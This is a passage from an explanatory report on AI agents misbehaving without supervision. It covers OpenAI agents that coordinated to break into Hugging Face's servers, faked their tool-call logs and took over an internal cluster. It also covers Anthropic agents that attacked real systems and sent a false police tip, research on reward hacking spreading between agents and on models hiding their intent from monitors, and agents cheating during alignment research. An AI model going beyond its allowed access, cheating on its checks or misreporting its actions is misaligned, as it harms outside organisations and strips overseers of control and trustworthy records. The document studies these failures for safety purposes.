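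The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI models. Two METR investigators and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

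Some of the exercises had no solution, because the specified flaw could not give access to the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they all installed software from one shared internal service. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task used this service to leave a request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages there, and by 13 July they had sent over 70,000 messages and files. They appointed coordinators, divided up the work and told one another when to hold off.

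The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the exercises. But they had read a paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. They spent most of their joint effort trying to fool this check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include it, so an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag straight away.

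On 10 July, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Over the next three days, agents used these credentials and previously unknown security flaws to enter Hugging Face's own systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran programs on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

METR used AI to classify the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 were seeking access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 were seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. Learning about the scorer was the main goal for about 60%, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. With either goal, the agents were mostly trying to get a passing score. The goals also overlap, since the record of an earlier attempt might contain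 both an answer and clues about scoring.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR also found an agent that refused to take part because the activity was malicious, and others that limited what they did.

The agents developed a crude approval system. One asked the group for permission to email a dataset's owner from a hacked account, and another, apparently the one that had found the exposed credentials, vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person. Another time, an agent announced a plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when nobody replied. These approvers were poor substitutes for a human supervisor because they shared the aim of beating the test.

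METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person. It found between three and six, and none alerted anyone. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, while others saw no way to do it. One wrote, "We can notify? No user." OpenAI's agents were running alone, but METR found that even those that noticed they had no contact did not look for one.

Agents also learned to falsify the record of their own tool calls, so the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. About 7% of the transcripts contained such calls. All the cases METR found were small experiments, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer, not people. But an owner who reads an agent's log afterward relies on the same kind of record.

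The investigation had limits. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions with METR, and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted. The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so METR relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. METR found no sign that these agents lied, but was not confident it would have noticed.

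### When people noticed

Agents had been leaving one another messages since May, during training. OpenAI's staff saw parts of the problem three times before the attack, according to the company's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What people saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders handling the July outage did not grasp the importance of the messages |
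| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents that were using the shared service to communicate and to reach other systems | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 4–5 July | The shared service crashed, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July |
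| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and the next day linked the activity to Hugging Face |

The rebuild erased the old messages, but agents were communicating again within about 20 hours of the restart, according to METR's data. OpenAI's staff had treated the earlier episode as a security fault in one service and repaired that service.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, while OpenAI did not discover its own part until 20 July. The attack had faded well before then. A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR could not determine why. Other agents then turned to OpenAI's internal network, and by 19 July they had administrator control of a research cluster.

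Nobody here was supervising the agents in the ordinary sense of following their work. The people who responded to alerts saw one symptom at a time, much as an approver sees one action at a time. Tens of thousands of agents were running in parallel, so a person assigned to watch them could have read only a tiny fraction of what they did.

### Anthropic's agents on real systems

OpenAI's disclosure prompted other companies to look through their own records. Two days later, on 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. It eventually reported four incidents in which its models had attacked real organisations during hacking exercises. In each case, the instructions said there was no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open.

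The earliest incident, from January, involved an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.6. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes how the model accidentally disabled its practice target, which made the exercise impossible. It tried eight times to leave the task but could not. It then found another organisation's computer, assumed it was part of the exercise, gained administrator access and viewed one person's private information. The model raised the possibility that the computer belonged to an outsider in only 1% of its reasoning passages.

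Anthropic identified two recurring faults in these incidents. One was biased reasoning, in which Claude disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. The January incident came to light about eight months later, in September.

The company's October report covers less serious actions on ordinary websites. In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip. The tip said the sender recalled seeing someone who matched "the description" near a street named on the page. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the page contained no description of a suspect. The agent also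 invited the police to get in touch but left the contact fields blank.

The agent had not broken an explicit rule. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the agent's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. Anthropic believes that Claude was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, but the police still received a false statement.

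The tip went to spam, and no homicide investigator received it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted, and told the police nine days later. The police department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Most of that delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. A person asked to approve the submission would have had a good chance of stopping it, since the text was short and plainly untrue.

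The other cases in the report had several different causes:

- Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final step of a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page.
- An unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident.
- Claude Mythos Preview met an error in a university's public analysis tool, then exploited a flaw in the university's server to finish its calculations.
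- Claude Mythos 5 twice obtained public data that the agencies concerned offered only for a fee.

The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic's agents filed 20 visa applications on the US State Department's website. All were incomplete, and the department did not consider them.

*Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic classes most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. The university server incident fits this description because the agent met an obstacle and found a way past it. The police tip fits less well because there was no obstacle, and training an agent to give up sooner would not have taught it to keep practice text out of a murder inquiry.

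### How cheating spreads between agents

In the Hugging Face attack, some agents gave their peers' conduct as a reason to join in. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested the effect of such examples in 17 preregistered experiments. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each session that submitted work as one agent, and most of the agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna.

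Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which required a wrong answer. For example, a test might require a program to return 5 for 2 + 2. Correct code would return 4 and fail, but an agent could cheat by adding a line that returns 5 only for those numbers. The instructions prohibited such tricks and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

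In the team experiments, agents could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed all the visible tests, including the faulty test.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates or record | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a statement that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
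| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A record containing a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The 33% came mainly from the statement about acceptance. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when their instructions included that statement. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when the record was empty and the statement was missing. Both groups had the same rule against cheating.

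Vaid then showed agents the same cheat with different labels to test whether they copied it because it had been approved or simply because they had seen an example. When an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Approval therefore matters, but agents also copied a method that they could see worked. The AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet a third of the agents that saw its decisions still cheated.

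Cheating also carried over to new work. Among agents that moved on to a second problem with an empty record, 70% cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat in their first record, compared with 32% if their first record had been empty. The gap almost disappeared (39% against 32%) when a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes. This supports the idea that a fresh context can stop an agent from continuing bad behaviour, which the simulated fund experiments suggested only indirectly.

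To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. No submission carried an "accepted" label. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Vaid controlled only the first cheater's position, so some of that gap may reflect problems that tempted whole neighbourhoods to cheat. The experiments that changed a single line of the record are stronger evidence of causation.

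Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. A chat message pointing out the faulty test and the rule limited cheating to 20% when the cheat had no label, but cheating was still at 82% with the same message once the record showed the cheat as accepted.

A test of one agent at a time misses this effect because nobody else's work is there to copy. Suppose 16 agents each have the 7% chance of cheating that Vaid measured for agents working alone, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them cheats is

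1 − 0.93¹⁶ ≈ 69%.

If the automatic check accepts that cheat and the whole team sees it, about 94% will cheat in the next round. If nobody cheats in the first round, about 4% will. The expected share of cheats in the second round is therefore

0.69 × 94% + 0.31 × 4% ≈ 66%.

A developer who had tested the agents separately would have expected 7%. The model and its rules are the same in both cases, and only the material the agent sees has changed. The larger the group, the more likely it is that some agent will cheat first, so a low individual rate offers less protection.

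The results vary by model. When agents could see one accepted cheat, 86% of gpt-4.1 agents cheated, up from 9%, as did 58% of gpt-5.6-terra agents, up from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This doesn't establish that Claude models in general resist bad examples, because Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues (2026) found Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

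All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The spread was also limited, since all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on their second problem. But the ExploitGym runs had both impossible tasks and peers the agents could see, and joining in there meant breaking into another company's computers.

### Loss of control or poor containment?

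News reports soon described OpenAI's agents as "rogue", including in the headlines of *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Fatimah quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling it "a significant security incident". OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

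Others blame the people who set up the tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* attributes Anthropic's hacking incidents to a set-up error, not "a model deciding to break out". On this reading, "rogue" is misleading because it shifts attention from the company that left the connection open to the software that used it. Who is to blame may also matter in court. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer quoted by SC Media, warns that AI companies could face criminal cases when their agents attack real organisations.

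Poor containment explains Anthropic's hacking incidents well. The models had false information about where they were, and closing the connection would have prevented every attack. Poor containment also explains much of how OpenAI's agents got so far. They had impossible tasks, a shared service and no cyber safeguards, and staff let a test continue after an alert on 27 June. OpenAI says the protections on its public products would have detected the behaviour.

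A faulty sandbox gave the agents a way out, but it doesn't explain why so many used it. OpenAI's agents often recognised that they were exceeding their task, and they regained internet access after the company blocked their earlier route. Some damaged their own chances of passing to gather information for the group. One agent with a large remaining budget worried that such an experiment would end its run early, but agreed after others urged it to "SACRIFICE". Loss of control through agents adopting one another's goals can explain that choice in a way that a faulty sandbox cannot.

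The disagreement is partly about what "rogue" means. OpenAI's agents were rogue for at least eleven days in July if the word means that their owner no longer controlled them. There is much weaker evidence that they turned against OpenAI in pursuit of an aim of their own. Nearly all of them were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set. METR found only rare and weak signs that they intended to hide from people, and some agents waited for their access to return when Hugging Face revoked it. "Out of control" would be more accurate than "rogue", which suggests a rebellion that the records do not show.

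Each reading also points to a different remedy. Better isolation would help with hacking tests, which can run without the internet. But an agent that fills in forms or buys supplies needs access to real websites, so isolating it to prevent a false police tip would also prevent it from doing its job. For such agents, it matters more how likely they are to push past a limit and how well the developer specifies the limits.

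### Why incidents do not give a rate

To calculate how often agents misbehave, researchers need to know how many had the opportunity. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and, according to The Next Web, found four models that had reached the open internet. That is about one per 120 million transcripts, but the useful rate would count only runs in which a model had an accidental connection and a task it could not finish. The number of such runs is unknown.

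The OpenAI figures depend just as much on which group is counted. Of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched, about 1,200, or a few per cent, used the message board. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined the attack. These 533 agents are not independent tests of how a model behaves. The agents read the same messages, and one agent's success drew in hundreds of others, so the attack is statistically closer to one event than to 700.

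Known incidents are also a biased sample, because somebody has to find and disclose them. Anthropic found the police tip while reviewing old transcripts, and a company that never does such a review has nothing to report. A longer list of incidents may therefore reflect a more thorough search. METR's work at OpenAI did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. Its agreement with Anthropic is broader and includes transcripts from outside the incident period, which could help show how the same models behave when nothing has gone wrong.

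Ordinary use could be more or less dangerous than the tests make it look. OpenAI was running an unusually persistent model on impossible hacking tasks with safeguards off, which few customers would do. But customers give agents real passwords and real money, and many have no security team to notice an outage or an odd login.

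## Can an agent be trained to behave well when nobody is watching?

Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were trying to get a passing score, and much of a modern agent's training rewards that. Training can also make agents more honest and more willing to stop, and several methods have cut misconduct sharply in experiments. The evidence for these gains is stronger in short tests than in long unsupervised runs. Developers can't always tell whether a model behaves better in general or only in situations that look like tests.

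### How training can reward cheating

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on tasks that software can mark, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a bug with tests that correct code should pass. It works in a cycle:

1. The model attempts the same task several times, using tools in a sandbox.
2. A program called a checker gives each attempt a reward, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
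3. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward.
4. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The model becomes more likely to repeat the steps of above-average attempts and less likely to repeat the steps of below-average ones.
5. The cycle starts again with other tasks.

Suppose an agent has to fix a program that miscalculates invoice tax, and the checker runs five tests. The agent makes eight attempts and earns an average reward of 0.5.

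| What the agent did | Attempts | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the calculation | 2 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Wrote in the five expected answers | 2 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Tried honestly and failed | 3 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Stopped and explained that it could not find the fault | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

The checker receives only the test results, so the cheats get the same reward as the honest repairs. Training also discourages the honest report as strongly as a failed repair.

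Cheating can then spread quickly. In a simplified form of training, an agent learns to imitate its own successful attempts, in proportion to how often each kind occurred. If honest attempts pass 40% of the time and cheating attempts pass 90%, each round multiplies the odds of cheating by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. An agent that starts by cheating in 5% of attempts would cheat in 37% after three rounds and 87% after six.

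If a better checker catches a share *d* of the cheats, their pass rate falls to 0.9(1 − d). Cheating stops becoming more common once this rate is below the honest pass rate. In this example, the checker must catch more than 56% of cheats. If honest attempts pass only 5% of the time, it must catch more than 94%. On an impossible task it must catch every cheat, because honest attempts never pass. Impossible tasks like those in OpenAI's hacking exercises are therefore especially dangerous in training.

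In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) distinguish this kind of cheating, which they call specification gaming, from goal misgeneralisation. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent learns a substitute goal that matched the real one during training but differs from it in use. Their example is an agent that sends spam to maximise the number of email replies.

### Whether the habit spreads beyond the training tasks

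A model that learns to cheat on faulty coding tests can carry the habit into other situations. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real Anthropic coding tasks where those cheats could work.

The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases.

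Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts then made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks. The experiment shows that this failure can happen, but it doesn't reliably estimate how likely it is in commercial models, because the researchers supplied the cheats and chose tasks that were vulnerable to them.

### What changes to training have achieved

The most direct remedy is to stop rewarding cheating. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, preventing the model from reward hacking also prevented the wider misconduct. Developers can do this by hiding some tests, blocking the agent's access to the checker's files and removing impossible tasks.

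Commercial models also provide some evidence. Anthropic found that biased reasoning, one of the two faults behind its hacking incidents, has declined across its released models over time. It suspects, with some evidence, that updated training environments are responsible, but it could not identify a single root cause.

Developers can also limit the wider effects of reward hacking by telling the model during training that it is acceptable, a technique known as inoculation prompting. When MacDiarmid and colleagues tried this, the model still cheated almost every time it could, but its other misconduct fell by 75–90%. This is likely because permitted cheating no longer teaches the model that it is the kind of system that breaks rules. The technique is not enough for an unsupervised agent, whose owner still needs it not to cheat.

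Another approach is to score the agent's whole trajectory. A grader, usually another model, reads the agent's steps and lowers the score for actions such as editing the tests or using a password without permission. Syed and colleagues list this process-based supervision among the main responses to misaligned agents. In the tax example, it would distinguish the two honest repairs from the two cheats, even though all four passed.

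However, the agent may learn to fool the grader. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Light use of the penalty improved the model's conduct. With heavier use, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention. Such training can therefore damage the record an owner would rely on to find out what an unsupervised agent did.

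A developer can also teach a model written principles and train it to reason about them before it acts. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tried this on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. The principles banned covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information from the user. Across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. This is the largest measured improvement among these methods, but the models may have behaved better partly because they recognised that they were being tested.

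### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of an agent when instructions run out

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish the principles they want their models to learn. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Anthropic published the current version of its constitution for its Claude models in January 2026.

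The two companies have different rules for how a model should fill gaps in its instructions. Under the Spec, the model should work out what OpenAI, the developer and the user intend and value. It may point out something the user has overlooked, but may not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually want as the user's decision. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also rules out a model pursuing "benefiting humanity" on its own initiative.

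Anthropic relies more on the model's own character. It wants Claude to ask what a highly ethical and competent professional would do in its position, and sets few absolute rules. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, also contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on virtue. But for now, Anthropic also ranks support for human oversight above Claude's other ethical judgments. Claude may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but may not use deception or sabotage to resist correction.

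In practice, the two documents give similar guidance for the situations that matter most for an unsupervised agent. The Spec's examples in the table come mainly from Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*.

| Situation | Model Spec | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| The permitted route fails | An agent disputing a $150 airline fee may not invent a death in the family to get a refund. It admits failure and asks whether to pay. | Report that there is no way to do the task as specified, and do not get round a safeguard. |
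| A step could do serious damage | Stay within the agreed budget and deadline, even if exceeding them would help the user. | Take special care before destructive actions, when a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. |
| The situation looks like a test | Treat side effects as real unless told otherwise. | Be slow to conclude that a situation is unreal, and consider the stakes if it is real. |
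| Nobody seems to be watching | If model tests turn out to be running without monitoring, stop work and alert people. | If no human knows that a process is still running, bring it to an orderly close or seek attention. |

Either document would have ruled out sending the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because nobody at Anthropic wanted example text in a real murder inquiry and a competent professional would not have sent it.

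Cases are harder when an instruction has more than one sensible reading. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent whose user had told it not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and turned off security alerts. A model trying to work out the user's intent or act as a good professional could make that mistake sincerely.

thezvi criticises the Spec's new examples for having answers that are too obvious to teach a model much about difficult decisions. The airline example fits the criticism, since inventing a death is dishonest under any reasonable principle. A more useful example might involve a supplier whose bank details have changed and who mentioned the change in an email last month. Paying could be correct or could complete a fraud.

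OpenAI also made controlling and communicating side effects a user-level principle, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Users can explicitly override principles at that level, whereas only OpenAI can change those at the top. thezvi regrets the change but notes that users may already have had this power in practice.

Both companies give reasons for their principles. Anthropic argues that training a model on a narrow rule can teach it something unintended about itself. A model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it serves. MacDiarmid and colleagues' results support the general idea, because their model also learned more than the rewarded behaviour.

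OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave, but the company acknowledges that they don't yet fully reflect it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how closely they do. OpenAI is also exploring training methods to help models understand the principles behind the rules.

### Learning when to stop

When its instructions don't cover a situation, an agent can ask for guidance, decline, or take a reversible step. Developers can train this choice like any other skill if they sometimes reward stopping.

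Suppose a verified success earns 1, an honest failure earns 0, and a truthful report that the agent has stopped earns *s*. An agent with a chance *q* of succeeding honestly then does better to try if q is greater than s. Suppose also that a cheat always passes the tests, but a second check catches it with probability *d* and imposes a penalty *c*. The expected reward for cheating is

(1 − d) − dc.

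If success earns 1, the second check catches 80% of cheats and there is no penalty, cheating is worth 0.2 on average. On an impossible task, the agent learns to stop only if stopping earns more than that. But a reward that high also teaches it to give up on any task where its chance of succeeding honestly is lower than the reward for stopping. With a penalty of 1 for getting caught, cheating is worth −0.6, so even a small reward for stopping is enough. A large penalty will make the agent too timid, though, if the check wrongly flags honest work.

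If a simulated user answers every question during training, the agent can learn that asking always solves the problem. It then has little experience of what to do when a real user doesn't reply. Training should therefore include runs in which nobody answers, and reward the agent for leaving its work in a state that a person can easily continue from.

In one of the Spec's examples, an agent may pay a supplier's recurring invoices of up to $5,000 without asking, but must stop if the bank details change. Suppose the details change on a $4,000 invoice, and paying late costs $40. If the agent pays and the new account belongs to a thief, the firm loses $4,000, so waiting is better whenever the chance of fraud is above 1%. The agent can hold that payment, leave a note and continue with the other invoices. Anthropic's constitution similarly encourages Claude to make its choices clear and reversible,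 and to keep working productively while it waits.

Stopping can cause harm. An agent that halts halfway through moving a customer database could leave both the old and new copies unusable. It should finish the move or restore the old copy, whichever it can do safely, and then stop. An agent also needs a way to stop, which Claude lacked in the January hacking exercise.

The owner has to decide some things before the run, such as how long a payment can wait and whom the agent should alert. Otherwise, even a well-trained agent has to guess which delay is acceptable.

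### Agents that do alignment research

Developers increasingly use agents to improve the training itself. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy (excessive agreement with users) with little human involvement. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested the idea on ten kinds of failure. The work came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme.

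| Failure | Behaviour the agents had to reduce | Test the agents never saw |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's false belief | Repeated pushback on false claims |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a harmful request disguised by a trick | A new family of tricks |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | An agent using tools |
| Power seeking | Gaining an advantage by secret or harmful means | New text-based games |
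| Deception | Stating a known falsehood under pressure | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a supplied source does not support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Letting someone's demographic group shape the text | New occupations and scenes |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information wrongly | Cases under European privacy law |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting the measure of success | Games that set reward against ethics |
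| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Science questions |

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes and received a score. They shared results through a forum and started each new attempt in a fresh session, with a memory file of what they had tried.

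The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A model that improved from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined several benchmarks with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one of them fails to improve. Closing 50% of the gap on one benchmark and 8% on another gives a combined score of 20%, while an ordinary average would give 29%. This made it harder for an agent to score well by improving only the easiest benchmark.

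The best-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten unseen tests. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They mostly reduced the same failures in Petri, a tool in which one AI system invents scenarios to draw out bad behaviour in another. For reward hacking, this suggests that better behaviour can spread to new tasks, as cheating can.

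To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while the people closed 20%.

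The comparison favored the agents because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts and so was more likely to have benefited from luck. Another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), calls the human methods "one-shot" and drops "Reliably" from the title. Even so, the agents were much cheaper, at roughly $4 an hour for each agent's use of the model, compared with $150 for a researcher.

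The researchers then had an agent help train a model slightly stronger than itself. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which raised the early version's alignment score to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. The winning method used only about 2,400 examples. But the early version had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 was also optimising the same Petri score that the researchers reported, so there was no independent test of the result.

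Some of the agents cheated while doing this safety work. Chen and colleagues had a monitor examine all 1,601 trajectories, and confirmed cheating in 39 (2.4%). In 26, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer. Some trajectories fell into more than one group. None of these attempts became a reported result.

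Even an unbiased checker can reward cheating if its scores are noisy, because an agent can resubmit the same work and keep the best score. If the noise is normally distributed, the best of ten identical submissions scores on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true quality. The 2.4% figure covers only the cases that were caught, and the monitor that confirmed each case ran on the same model as the agents.

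All ten selected methods also reduced the ability to follow precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. They still passed the capability check because it was too small to reliably detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. A model that lies less but follows instructions less well could be a poor choice for unsupervised work.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes a broader objection to this kind of research. It argues that parts of alignment research are too vague to check easily, so agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be confident in a model that was still unsafe. This could happen even if the agents were honest.

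Chen and colleagues avoided most of this problem by choosing failures with established benchmarks, and they don't claim that their results extend to research without such benchmarks. The failures of long unsupervised runs are among the hardest to measure. The researchers note that some may appear only over days of work, which would make each experiment far slower than a 30-minute training run.

### Models that recognise a test

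All of these results depend on tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only during it. Schoen and colleagues found that after training, their models reasoned more often about being tested, and that this awareness reduced covert actions. Part of the fall in covert actions from 13% to 0.4% may therefore have occurred because the models got better at recognising tests, not because they would behave better outside them.

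Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 80% of test runs and 10% of real ones. If it misbehaves 1% of the time when suspicious and 10% of the time otherwise, its measured rate of misbehavior will be 2.8%, while its real rate will be 9.1%. Suspicion can also make a model careless, because it thinks nothing is real. If the two rates are reversed for that reason, the measured rate will be 8.2% and the real rate 1.9%.

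OpenAI recently found that models that often reasoned about being tested obeyed warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Its experiments suggest that what a model thinks a test is measuring helps explain the gap. For example, a model that believes its hacking skill is being tested might treat a warning as part of the puzzle. An agent that wrongly believes it is in a test can be dangerous for the same reason, as when Anthropic's agents attacked real organisations during exercises.

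OpenAI also found that models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use. This is the best reply to the objection, because it means a test can help a developer choose the safer of two models even if it gives the wrong failure rate for both. But an owner deciding whether to leave an agent alone needs to know how often it will fail, which a ranking doesn't show.

Developers are trying to make tests harder to recognise. OpenAI removes identifying details from real conversations and has different models continue them from the same point. For agents, another model uses the original files and recorded results to imitate the tools' responses, but small inconsistencies in those responses can still reveal that it is a test. In the experiment with Sonnet 5, Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that made the model more aware of being tested.

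Tests can also miss misconduct for reasons other than a model recognizing that it is being tested. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not detect the faults behind its hacking incidents. The company has since added a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution, so a model must either stop or break the rules. OpenAI warns that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so developers will have to keep replacing such tests.

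## Can automated checks replace a human supervisor?

Automated checks can do much of a supervisor's work of approving and stopping actions. They already handle plainly dangerous commands better than the inattentive reviewers in Anthropic's experiment. They do much worse when the danger depends on what the owner wanted but never wrote down. They also raise false alarms, which nobody is there to sort out when an agent runs unattended.

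### One deletion and five layers of protection

Suppose a company asks an agent to free up space on its test server by deleting old databases. The company's online shop has depended on one database there, orders_copy, since an emergency repair last spring, but the agent mistakes it for a leftover and issues the command to delete it. Five layers of protection could prevent or limit the loss.

**Permissions** determine what the agent's account may do. If the account can only read data, the server refuses a delete command, whatever the agent's reasons. But this agent's job is to delete databases, so it can't do its job with a read-only account. The owner could let it delete databases only on the test server, which is a sensible limit but wouldn't protect the important database that somebody put there by mistake.

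**A sandbox** could keep the agent away from the database server. According to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, the coding agent Codex can by default write only inside its working folder and has no network access. An agent with those limits could still delete a database file in its own folder. Agents running without them have deleted users' files. In July 2026, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux explained a handful of such reports about GPT-5.6 (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said that most often, the user had given Codex full access without a sandbox or automated review, and the model deleted the user's home folder by mistake while trying to set up a temporary one.

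**Fixed rules** are ordinary code that checks a command before it runs. A rule could block the deletion of any database that has received a query in the past 30 days. This rule would save orders_copy, which the shop queries constantly, but only if somebody thought of it beforehand.

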